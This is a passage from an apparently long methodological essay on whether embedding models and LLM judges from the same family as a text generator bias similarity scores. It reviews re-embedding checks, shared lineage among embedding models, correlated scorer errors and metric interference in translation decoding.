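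The human-written answers have a weaker version of the same problem, since one person set all the reference ratings. Before running any experiment, Vera Pichardo identified 14 of the 69 answers as ones another reader might reasonably rate differently. A second rater could easily reverse the order of Claude and GPT-4o, which are only three answers apart, but would be less likely to close the gap of about 15 answers between Claude and SSR with Voyage's embeddings.

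### What independence costs

Vera Pichardo presents the choice between SSR and a language model as a trade-off between independence and accuracy. SSR uses a different mechanism from the generator, but with Voyage's embeddings it was right 23 percentage points less often than Claude on the generated answers. Whether that price is worth paying depends partly on what the ratings are for. If a researcher averages the ratings of n answers, and the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

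(mean error)² + error variance / n

Collecting more answers reduces only the second term. With n answers, the total is 0.053 + 0.213/n for Claude and 0.006 + 0.870/n for SSR. Claude is more accurate for a single answer, but SSR becomes more accurate at around 14 answers. With 100 answers, the typical error is about 0.23 points for Claude and 0.12 for SSR.

This argument favours SSR only if its mean error is close to zero in the survey being scored, but the reported +0.08 is an average over eight topics with very different errors. On ease of use, SSR's ratings were on average 1.02 points higher than Claude's. Claude matched the target for 82% of those answers and was never off by more than a point, so its mean error there was within 0.18 of zero. SSR therefore rated those answers between 0.8 and 1.2 points too high on average. By the same reasoning, it rated answers about importance between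 0.4 and 0.7 points too low on average.

These errors nearly cancel out across the eight topics, but in a survey about ease of use they would remain even if it collected more answers. SSR did better on purchase intent, the subject of Maier and colleagues' surveys. On that topic, SSR matched the target for 70% of the generated answers, and Claude matched it for 57%.

A researcher worried only about model family could instead use a language model from a different developer. GPT-4o is, as far as is known, no more closely related to Claude than Voyage's embedding model is, and it matched 75% of the targets, while SSR matched 50%. This doesn't protect against errors that language models share. To catch those, Vera Pichardo suggests using a language model for the main ratings and SSR as a check, with a person reviewing any answer on which they differ by more than one point. Many of those disagreements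 would probably be SSR's mistakes, but reviewing them could also reveal the shared errors.

### Later uses of SSR

Later studies have applied SSR to other products and models. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, surveyed 461 American soft-drink buyers about eight brands and had GPT-4o answer as a "digital twin" of each person. SSR produced more varied ratings than asking GPT-4o for numbers, but they were still more positive and less varied than the buyers' own. This result is less favourable than Maier and colleagues', perhaps partly because Kaiser and colleagues assigned each answer to the single most similar point on the scale, which removes the spread that the original version of SSR builds in.

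GPT-4o also wrote the anchors in that study, so it wrote both texts in every comparison. If its style was equally strong in all the anchors, that style would have had little effect on which anchor was nearest. Kaiser and colleagues don't name their embedding model, so it is unclear whether it was related to GPT-4o.

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 31B to write the answers and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to compare them with six sets of anchors. The simulated respondents stood in for 94 women in India who had rated three sunscreen concepts. The study shows that researchers can run SSR with models from different developers. But because they tested only one embedding model, it doesn't show whether one related to Gemma would have given different ratings.

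Another part of their study did use one family on both sides. OpenAI models coded the reasons the women gave for their ratings, such as price or distrust of the claims, and an OpenAI model then tried to predict those reasons without seeing what the women had written. On 30 difficult cases, the predicted and actual sets of reasons overlapped by only 20% on average. Estimates of purchase intent had an average error of 2.28 points when they used the predicted reasons, compared with 1.76 when they used none. Sharing a family evidently didn't guarantee a good result, but its effect is unknown because there was no unrelated model for comparison.

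None of these experiments compares a related embedding model with an unrelated one on text from more than one generator. Researchers could extend Vera Pichardo's experiment into a crossed design, because the generated answers, anchors and code are public. They would have GPT-4o answer the same 345 prompts, then use SSR to rate both the existing and the new answers with OpenAI's embeddings and with Voyage's. People would need to rate the answers too, since the two generators may differ in how closely they follow the prompt.

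## Do published conclusions survive a change of embedding model?

A re-embedding check repeats an analysis on the same texts with a different embedding model. In the studies that have run this check, large differences between groups of texts kept their direction and much of their size, but rankings and finer statistics often changed. A changed result alone doesn't show whether circular scoring was the cause, because embedding models can also differ in accuracy, as OpenAI's and Voyage's did in SSR.

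### The gap between models and people

In the largest check, Davey and colleagues tested whether language models give less varied answers than people do. They used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers. They had 23 models from five families (Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Aya Expanse) answer every prompt 50 times, producing 448,500 texts. For each prompt, they compared the average similarity among one model's answers with the average similarity among the human answers.

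Their main analysis used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They then re-embedded every text with BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and added a measure that needs no embedding model. It breaks each answer into overlapping sequences of four characters and divides the number of sequences two answers share by the number found in either. "Closes" contains *clos*, *lose* and *oses*, while "closed" contains *clos*, *lose* and *osed*. The two words share two of the four sequences, so they score 0.5.

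| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | +0.200 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | +0.200 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | +0.143 |
| Shared character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 | +0.141 |

The gap was positive in all 13 languages under all four measures. Because the gap also appears in character overlap, the basic finding doesn't depend on the choice of embedding model. Answer length doesn't explain the gap, although the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters reduced the gap only from 0.143 to 0.134 under BGE-M3 and from 0.141 to 0.138 under character overlap.

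The size of the gap is harder to compare across measures. The gap is more than a quarter smaller under BGE-M3 than under the other two embedding models, but BGE-M3 also rates the human answers as more similar to each other, which limits how much higher the language models' answers can score. As a share of the largest possible gap (1 minus the human average), the gap is 58% under OpenAI's model, 60% under Qwen's and 52% under BGE-M3. The character measure uses a different scale, so it is a coincidence that its gap is close to BGE-M3's.

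The comparison also sets one model, sampled repeatedly, against several people. Davey and colleagues made a fairer comparison between different models and different people and found a smaller gap of +0.093, but they reported it only with OpenAI's embeddings. Their re-embedding check therefore doesn't cover the claim that different companies' models write alike, which Jiang and colleagues had made using the same embedding model.

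The order of the languages was less stable than the overall gap. Russian had the largest gap under all three embedding models but came eighth under character overlap. English came second with OpenAI's embeddings, sixth with BGE-M3's and joint seventh with Qwen's. Basque came last every time, with gaps ranging from +0.107 under Qwen's embeddings to +0.001 under character overlap. Among the other twelve languages, the embedding models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.85, but the correlation with the character-overlap ranking was only 0.38 (p = 0.20).

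One explanation for the differences between languages held up better across embedding models. The better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were. Each standard deviation increase in translation quality was associated with a gap 0.036 to 0.039 larger, depending on the embedding model. This agreement is more informative than the language rankings, though Davey and colleagues didn't report the same regression for character overlap.

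### One embedding model as reward and evaluator

Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B both to train and to evaluate their Qwen3-VL-4B system for explaining mismatched news images, which gave them a stronger reason to check their scores. They rescored the results with all-mpnet-base-v2 and the Mistral-based e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

The table shows the trained system's lead over the original Qwen3-VL-4B, calculated from their scores out of 100. "Familiar" means the altered details, such as a particular country's flag, also appeared in training.

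| Score | Qwen embeddings | all-mpnet-base-v2 | e5-mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual description, familiar details | 59.9 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| Visual description, new details | 47.9 | 43.5 | 44.7 |
| Explanation, familiar details | 57.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Explanation, new details | 48.6 | 42.6 | 40.0 |

The lead shrank by 5% to 18% but never fell below 40 points. Even if the whole reduction came from circular scoring, the trained system would still be far ahead. Some of the reduction may only reflect differences in how widely the embedding models spread their scores.

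This check provides much less evidence about the reward, because about 91% of the improvement came before the reward was introduced. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate reference answers, without any influence from the embedding model, and its visual-description score on familiar details rose from 23.16 to 77.52. The second stage rewarded correct verdicts, correct mismatch types, proper formatting and similarity to the references, with similarity making up 30% of the maximum reward. This stage raised the score to 83.04.

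The reward stage added 5.5 points in that comparison and 3.1 to 3.6 in the other three, but Zeng and colleagues reported these gains only under the Qwen embedding model. In seven of the eight comparisons with an unrelated embedding model, the total lead shrank by more than the reward stage had added. The check therefore can't confirm the gain, though it doesn't show that the gain was an artefact, because the embedding models use different scales. Scoring the first-stage model's answers with the two unrelated embedding models would provide the missing comparison.

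Other results, which don't rely on embeddings, suggest that the second stage brought some real improvement. The system correctly identified the type of 89.76% of mismatches for familiar details, up from 86.77%, and 78.65% for new ones, up from 74.50%.

Results from a different training method show why the similarity scores need such support. Zeng and colleagues used the same reward to select pairs of better and worse answers, then trained the first-stage model to prefer the better ones. On familiar details, the model's explanation similarity rose from 78.98 to 83.91, above the final system's 82.54. But its Macro-F1, which measures how well it separates matching from mismatched images, fell from 90.21 to 75.08. One possible reason is that the similarity scores cover only mismatched images, so they don't fall when a system wrongly reports mismatches in matching images.

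They also had an AI judge compare the answers with the references. It gave the trained system 81.02 for visual descriptions and the original model 23.53. The judge was Qwen3-32B, so this check used a different type of scorer but stayed within the same model family.

### Changing the embedding model during training

In the studies above, changing the embedding model changed the scores but not the texts. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, changed the embedding model used in training and measured the outcome by whether the answers were correct. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems without giving it the solutions. The model made 64 attempts at each problem, and the training procedure treated the most common final answer as correct.

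Rewarding agreement alone can teach a model to repeat one line of reasoning, so the procedure also rewarded novelty:

novelty = 1 – ½ (average similarity within the group + highest similarity to any other attempt)

The procedure divided valid attempts into those that gave the most common answer and those that did not. It then rescaled novelty to run from 0 to 1 within each group. Attempts in the majority group earned between 0.5 and 1, and the others earned between –1 and –0.5. An unusual solution could therefore earn more than a repetitive one in its own group, but every attempt in the majority group earned more than any attempt outside it.

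The similarities came from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which belongs to the same family as the generator. Zhou and colleagues repeated the training with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and again without any novelty reward. The scores below are pass@16, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is the problem set used in training.

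| Source of the novelty reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 43.2% | 41.9% | 93.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 39.7% | 40.8% | 93.8% |
| No novelty reward | 27.0% | 34.8% | 88.7% |

The Qwen embedding model can't inflate these results, because an attempt counts as correct only if it matches the known answer. A family effect would mean that a related embedding model gives a more useful training signal, perhaps because it picks up finer differences between Qwen's solutions. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on a shared family, since with OpenAI's embeddings the novelty reward kept 78% of its benefit on AIME 2024, 85% on AIME 2025 and all of it on MATH-500.

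Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.5-point difference on AIME 2024 to truncation. OpenAI's embedding model accepts only about 8,000 tokens, while the generator could write up to 12,288, so the embedding model may have missed the ends of the longest solutions. But probably few solutions were that long, since the average after 105 training steps was 1,983 tokens, about a quarter of the embedding model's limit. The researchers didn't test their explanation, which they could have done by cutting every solution to the same length for both embedding models.

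Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3.5 points is about one problem, and the study gives a single result for each embedding model. Small changes to the method had effects of similar size. When the novelty formula used only the highest similarity and ignored the group average, the score fell to 39.8%, almost the same as with OpenAI's embeddings. For a version trained on a larger set of problems, the study reports 47.6% in its main results and 42.3% in a separate test, apparently at the same temperature. The embedding models also differ in size and age, and either difference could matter more than family.

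A fairer test for a family effect would train a second, unrelated generator with both embedding models. Zhou and colleagues trained OctoThinker-8B, which has a different architecture, and it scored 30.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.8% for majority voting alone. This suggests that the method isn't limited to Qwen generators. But the full method includes two changes besides the novelty reward, and they reported no OctoThinker run with OpenAI's embeddings.

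Zhou and colleagues also examined whether the similarity scores reflect reasoning or wording. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from another company, judged whether pairs of solutions used the same mathematical approach and agreed with the similarity ranking for 83.9% of pairs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reworded 300 solutions without changing the reasoning, their average cosine with the originals was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Identical texts have a cosine of 1, so rewording a solution lowered the cosine about half as much as replacing it with a different one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewording has only a marginal effect, but this comparison suggests that the novelty reward may have encouraged new wording as well as new reasoning.

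### Finer results that changed

Statistics that depend on the detailed arrangement of vectors can change with the embedding model even when broad differences survive. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps, embedded the text at each step with text-embedding-3-small, and clustered the vectors to see where each run settled. OpenAI developed both models, so the scoring was circular.

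Kaplanski compared several diagnostics under this embedding model with those under OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large and the unrelated all-mpnet-base-v2. Basin predictability is how accurately a classifier can predict a run's final cluster from its state just before the end. Its rank correlation with the original result was 0.80 under the larger OpenAI model and 1.00 under the unrelated one. Late sharpness dimension, which describes the geometry of a run's later steps, had rank correlations of –0.40 and 0.00, so its original ranking didn't carry over to either model.

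A family effect doesn't explain this pattern. It should make OpenAI's two embedding models agree with each other more than with the unrelated model, but for both diagnostics the unrelated model's ranking was closer to the original. The late sharpness dimension seems to depend heavily on the individual embedding model.

The exact correlations may mean little, because the study covers only five types of loop. If each ranking has five items, there are 120 possible orders. Of these, 31 have a correlation of –0.40 or lower with a fixed ranking, and 8 have a correlation of 0.80 or higher. Chance could therefore easily produce the difference between –0.40 and 0.00. Even so, a researcher can't rely on a ranking that two other embedding models fail to reproduce.

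Kaplanski calls a type of loop "attractor-like", meaning that it tends to settle into a recurring pattern, if it passes at least three of four tests. One test requires the form of recurrence to stay the same under different embedding models, but a type of loop can fail it and still meet the definition by passing the other three.

The study's main measure guards against some kinds of circular scoring. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens of text into a run raised this to about 67%, and Kaplanski counts only the difference, about 32 percentage points, as the effect of the insertion. Both figures come from the same generator and embedding model, so an influence that affects them equally cancels out.

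What similarity predicts can also depend on the embedding model, even when similarity rankings agree closely. Three embedding models ranked the 703 pairs of language models very similarly, but the link between a pair's similarity and its tendency to fail together changed with the embedding model.

These two results are compatible. Let x and y be similarity under two embedding models, and let z be how often a pair of language models fails together. If r(x, y) and r(x, z) are known, then r(y, z) can lie anywhere in the range

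r(x, y) × r(x, z) ± √[(1 – r(x, y)²)(1 – r(x, z)²)]

Suppose two similarity measures, x and y, have a correlation of 0.92, and x has a correlation of 0.30 with joint failure. The correlation between y and joint failure could be anywhere from about –0.10 to 0.65. Most real cases would be less extreme, but the link could disappear or double even though the embedding models rank the pairs almost identically. A high correlation between the two measures therefore isn't enough to show that a conclusion holds under both models, and a researcher has to repeat the analysis that supports it.

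### Can the published results reveal a family effect?

The results from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the family effect, because they include two generators that had no training on the task, Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-5.4-mini. The Qwen embedding model is related only to Qwen3-VL-4B, and the other two embedding models are related to neither generator. If those two embedding models treat both generators alike, Qwen3-VL-4B's lead over GPT-5.4-mini should be larger under the Qwen embedding model than under them, by the size of the family effect.

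| Qwen3-VL-4B's lead over GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen embeddings | all-mpnet-base-v2 | e5-mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual description, familiar details | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| Visual description, new details | 4.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Explanation, familiar details | 7.4 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| Explanation, new details | 10.2 | 10.2 | 14.4 |

Qwen also leads in visual descriptions under both unrelated embedding models, so the direction of its three-point lead does not depend on circular scoring. The estimated size of any family effect depends on the baseline. It ranges from –0.3 to +2.2 points against all-mpnet-base-v2, from –4.3 to –3.5 against e5-mistral, and from –2.2 to –0.9 against the average of the two. There is no sign of a large positive effect, but the two unrelated models differ too much to tell whether there is a small one.

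Part of that difference may come from missing answers. A generator that wrongly labels an image consistent with its claim gives no description or explanation of the mismatch, and GPT-5.4-mini missed many mismatches. The low average scores suggest that these cases counted as zero or close to it. Suppose Qwen described 35% of the mismatches and GPT described 25%, and all the descriptions were equally good. An embedding model that scored each description 0.8 would put Qwen 8 points ahead, while one that scored each 0.5 would put it 5 points ahead. Comparing scores only for images where both generators described a mismatch would remove this problem.

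The experiment by Davey and colleagues is better suited to the question because it has five generator families and an embedding model related to one of them. But their published tables average the Qwen embedding results over all 23 generators. Eight of those are Qwen models, so a family effect that added 0.03 to their similarity would raise the overall average by only about 0.01. The gap differs by more than that, 0.057, between OpenAI's embedding model and BGE-M3, though neither shares a known lineage with any of the generators. The matching gaps of +0.200 under OpenAI's and Qwen's embeddings therefore can't rule out a family effect.

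Davey and colleagues have released their code and derived measurements, which should allow a separate comparison for each generator. That comparison would have to account for the reasoning that five of the eight Qwen models wrote before answering, which the researchers embedded along with the answers. Most of these combined texts were much longer than the other families' texts, so an embedding model that handled long reasoning differently could appear to favour Qwen. The other three Qwen models wrote no separate reasoning, and their answers averaged 2,188 to 2,546 characters. Four of the Gemma 3 models averaged 2,332 to 2,584, so comparing these two groups under Qwen3-Embedding and BGE-M3 would largely avoid the problem.

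## How independent is a second embedding model?

The kind of independence a second embedding model needs in a re-embedding check depends on its purpose. To test for a family effect, it must be unrelated to the generator. To reduce error by averaging, it must also make different errors from the first embedding model. Choosing a model from a different developer does not guarantee either property.

Suppose an embedding model adds 0.05 to the scores of text from its own family. A researcher re-embeds the texts with another company's model, which learned from the first one and adds 0.04 to its own scores for them. The comparison appears to show a family effect of only 0.01, so circular scoring seems to inflate scores very little.

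### Shared origins behind different names

Different companies' embedding models can share a base model, as the four built on Mistral-7B do. Many also train on the same web text and public training sets, such as MS MARCO. Some companies use another developer's models to train their own or to write their training data.

According to *jina embeddings v5 text small*, Jina AI built the model of that name from Qwen3-0.6B-Base and trained it partly by distillation from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so it learned to imitate the larger model's embeddings. It is therefore related to Qwen generators in two ways, although its name doesn't mention Qwen. A smaller version, described in *jina embeddings v5 text nano*, starts from EuroBERT, which is unrelated to Qwen, but was also trained to imitate Qwen3-Embedding-4B. If Qwen3-Embedding-4B favours Qwen text, both models could have learned to do the same.

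Some embedding models with "Mistral" in their names are also connected to OpenAI through their training data. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced e5-mistral-7b-instruct, a Mistral model fine-tuned on synthetic data written by OpenAI's GPT models. Salesforce built SFR-Embedding-Mistral on top of it, according to *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024). *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024) reports that Linq-Embed-Mistral was also trained on examples written by GPT-4-turbo.

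Newer training sets mix text from several model families. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedding model trained on 16.1 million pairs of texts, of which various open-weight language models generated 8.4 million. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for another embedding model lists models from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA as sources of synthetic data. A researcher who wanted a scorer that had never learned from the writing model's family could not use this second model for text from any of those four families.

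Training an embedding model on one family's text doesn't necessarily raise the scores it gives that family. In the study of mismatched news images, Qwen3-VL-4B's lead over GPT-5.4-mini was larger under e5-mistral, which was trained on GPT-written text, than under all-mpnet-base-v2. If that training had greatly raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores, the lead should have been smaller under e5-mistral. This is weak evidence, because much older GPT models wrote the training data and the two embedding models differ in other ways.

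### How similar are embedding models?

Researchers can't compare two embedding models' vectors number by number, because the vectors may have different lengths and their entries don't correspond. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, avoided this problem with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). It first computes a table for each model, containing the similarity between every pair of texts. It then compares the two tables, E and E′:

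CKA(E, E′) = HSIC(E, E′) / √[HSIC(E, E) × HSIC(E′, E′)]

In the version they used, HSIC centres the two tables of similarities, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, apart from a constant that cancels out. CKA is therefore the cosine between the centred tables. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Caspari and colleagues applied CKA to 19 embedding models on five search datasets. Most models were closest to others in their own family, including OpenAI's two. But three models from different developers (bge-large, UAE-Large-V1 and mxbai-embed-large-v1) were almost identical, and bge-large was much closer to the other two than to the smaller bge models. Using one of these three to check another would be little better than running the same model twice.

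Of the open models compared, SFR-Embedding-Mistral was the closest to OpenAI's. This could be because of its GPT-written training data or because it was much larger than the other open models.

Two models with high CKA can still rank different texts as closest. Caspari and colleagues also had each model retrieve the ten passages most similar to a query, then divided the number of passages that both models retrieved by the number that at least one retrieved. Most pairs of models scored below 0.5, meaning they shared fewer than seven of their ten passages. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored about 0.6 at best and 0.18 on the largest dataset, where they shared about three passages in ten.

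These models are now old, but newer measurements also show that family matters. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 embedding models, including Qwen3, Gemini and OpenAI models. It describes the overall shape of each model's vectors with measures such as average similarity and the number of dimensions the vectors effectively use. Models from the same family had more similar shapes, whatever their size. The BGE, GTE and T5 families also clustered together, although they come from different developers. But two models can have the same overall shape and still disagree about which texts are close, so these measures are less informative than CKA for choosing a second scorer.

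Even CKA measures only how much two embedding models agree. Two models with identical faults would agree as completely as two perfect ones, so telling shared accuracy from shared error requires an outside standard, such as human ratings of similarity.

### What averaging can achieve

Shared errors limit how much a researcher gains by averaging several scorers. Suppose k embedding models each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors then has k variance terms of σ² and k(k – 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

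variance = σ² × [1 + (k – 1)ρ] / k

An average of n independent scorers would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of scorers:

n = k / [1 + (k – 1)ρ]

Three scorers with ρ = 0.75 count as 3/2.5 = 1.2 independent scorers. If each scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging the three scores reduces it only to 0.046, compared with 0.029 if the errors were independent. Ten such scorers would count as 1.29, and adding more could never raise the count above 1/ρ, or 1.33.

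The formula covers errors that vary from text to text, but not a fixed bonus. If one of three embedding models adds 0.03 to the scores of texts written by its own family, the average includes a bonus of 0.01. If all three models add 0.03 to those scores, the average includes the full 0.03.

Shared errors can help when a researcher subtracts one embedding model's scores from another's, as in a crossed design. The difference has a standard deviation of σ√[2(1 − ρ)]. With σ = 0.05, this is 0.071 for independent errors but only 0.035 for ρ = 0.75, because the shared errors cancel. A second embedding model that resembles the first can therefore be a good choice for detecting a family effect, as long as it doesn't also share the bonus.

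Estimating ρ for embedding models would require texts with human similarity ratings. The estimates below come from language models doing other tasks, so they are only indirect evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human labels as an error. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

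| Study | Scorers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last effective number is calculated from the formula. Some of this correlation is unrelated to the models' origins. An unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and an ambiguous sentence misleads people as well as models. In Kohli's data, ten human labels counted as about 5.8 independent ones, still far more than the nine models provided.

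Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence that an answer was correct than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of Kohli's 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

The studies differ on how much model family matters. In *SynthAVE*, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so two judges from the same family would count as 1.31 independent judges, and two from different families as 1.49. In Kohli's panel, the averages were closer, at 0.44 and 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to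 1.93, because the most accurate models tended to fail on the same difficult items.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in much larger collections of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, but the same increase in accuracy added only about 1.

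Shared errors can also suggest an undocumented connection between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A researcher could test embedding models for a similar pattern by checking whether they disagree most with human ratings on the same pairs of texts.

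### When the scorer also chooses the text

Using the first scorer to help choose the outputs makes for a harder test of the second scorer's independence. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of metric interference in machine translation. Its main experiment used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a model generates 20 candidate translations, a metric compares each candidate with the others, and the program keeps the one with the highest average score.

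They compared this with ordinary decoding, which builds one translation by always choosing the most likely next token. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics, while chrF counts shared character sequences. The scores are for English-to-Chinese translation.

| How the program chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
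| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each neural metric's score rose when the program used that metric to choose translations, while chrF fell. The fall in chrF alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Human ratings are better evidence. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose translations came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings.

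In individual translations, choosing by COMET raised COMET scores by almost 2 points even where chrF stayed the same, and choosing by BLEURT caused a similar but smaller distortion in COMET. The effect of choosing by BLEURT doesn't appear in the table's averages. BLEURT and COMET scores have a correlation of 0.75, so a researcher who optimized for one and evaluated with the other would still get a distorted result.

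Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and a metric scores them with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring candidate is the one with the largest error, which averages 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.037. If a second metric's errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.75 with the first's, it overrates that candidate by an average of 0.75 × 0.037, or about 0.028. A metric with independent errors wouldn't overrate it on average.

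Selecting texts by a metric's score raises that score whenever the metric makes errors, and more candidates raise it further. In the example, the average error rises from 0.037 with 20 candidates to 0.045 with 50. If the model that wrote the texts only shares a family with the metric, nobody has selected the texts for the metric's errors, so any family effect could raise or lower the score.

The effect was milder when a metric only filtered training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translations chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data it had selected. But filtering with one of them, CometKiwi, raised scores on every metric, including chrF, so the improvement was probably real. The interference mainly made it hard to tell which filter was best.

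MINTADJUST corrects inflated COMET scores by predicting what COMET would have scored without interference. It learns the usual relationship between COMET and four other metrics from translations that COMET didn't help to choose. For translations that COMET did help to choose, it replaces the COMET score with one predicted from the other four metrics. The other metrics may be distorted too, but usually less, and combining several can dilute their separate biases.

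Pombal and colleagues tested the correction against human rankings of translation systems in 11 language pairs. Their accuracy measure compares how confidently people and a metric rank one system above another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Every comparison included the system that had used COMET to choose its output.

| Metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
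| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX, another neural metric | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

The correction made almost no difference overall and a small difference among the strongest systems. Replacing COMET with MetricX made the rankings slightly less accurate, even though COMET was the metric that had interfered. An independent metric is of little use if it is a worse measure. A version of MINTADJUST trained only on word-overlap metrics scored 0.607, and a version that combined neural and word-overlap metrics, all using human references, scored 0.851.

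A researcher could adapt this method to circular scoring by first using text from unrelated generators to predict a Qwen embedding model's cosines from those of several unrelated embedding models. If the Qwen model's cosines for Qwen text were then higher than predicted, that would suggest a family effect, though an unusual feature of the text, such as its length, could produce the same result.

### Choosing a scorer

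In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) propose two safeguards for using language models to evaluate search systems. One is to reserve a model or a whole family for evaluation, so that no system under test uses it. The other is to have several models vote, excluding any that shares lineage with the system being judged.

One experiment shows what can happen when no evaluator is reserved for scoring. Researchers reordered the results of 60 systems from a search competition, using relevance labels from Umbrela, an evaluator based on a language model. This improved the results according to human assessors, so it was a sensible way to build a search system. But when Umbrela also evaluated the reordered results, it disagreed with the human assessors about which system was better in 18% of pairs, up from 8%. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels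 but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. This is an extreme case, since the same labels determined both the order and the score.

Leaving out related scorers is harder with cosines than with votes, because embedding models have different baselines. Suppose a Qwen generator and an OpenAI generator write equally good answers. Both sets of answers get an average cosine of 0.80 from a Qwen embedding model, 0.70 from an OpenAI one and 0.75 from BGE-M3. If each generator's related scorer is left out, the Qwen answers average (0.70 + 0.75)/2 = 0.725 and the OpenAI answers (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775, a gap of 0.05 between equally good generators. To avoid this, the researcher can put the scores on a common scale first, or exclude any scorer related to either generator from the whole comparison. Excluding one scorer loses little information if the scorers' errors are strongly correlated. At ρ = 0.75,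 going from three scorers to two reduces the effective number of independent scorers only from 1.20 to 1.14.

The rule also requires knowing which models are related, so a researcher can't fully apply it to OpenAI's current embedding models, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed their origins. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist even with a reserved model family, because models' training texts overlap.

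Where documentation exists, the first thing to check is the base model, then any teacher model and the generators that wrote synthetic training data. The product name is not enough, as the Jina models show. Older embedding models are useful as checks because a model released before a generator's family existed can't have learned from that family's text, but they may be less accurate or accept only short texts.

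A different kind of measure can protect against errors that embedding models share. Word-overlap measures such as chrF can't have a family effect, but chrF agrees poorly with human rankings, so it works better as a check than as a replacement. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, may catch a wrong fact in a near-copy that an embedding model places very close to the original. But an entailment model is also trained, so its origins still matter. Kohli's nine judges made many of the same errors on an entailment task, so a language model from the generator's family wouldn't become independent just by judging entailment instead of similarity.

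Finally, researchers have to keep a reserved scorer out of every decision that shapes the texts, including informal ones. A researcher who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest similarity score is selecting for that scorer's errors, much as the translation program did. The final comparison then needs a scorer that wasn't used to choose the prompt, and preferably new texts as well.

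## What can human judgments settle, and how many are needed?

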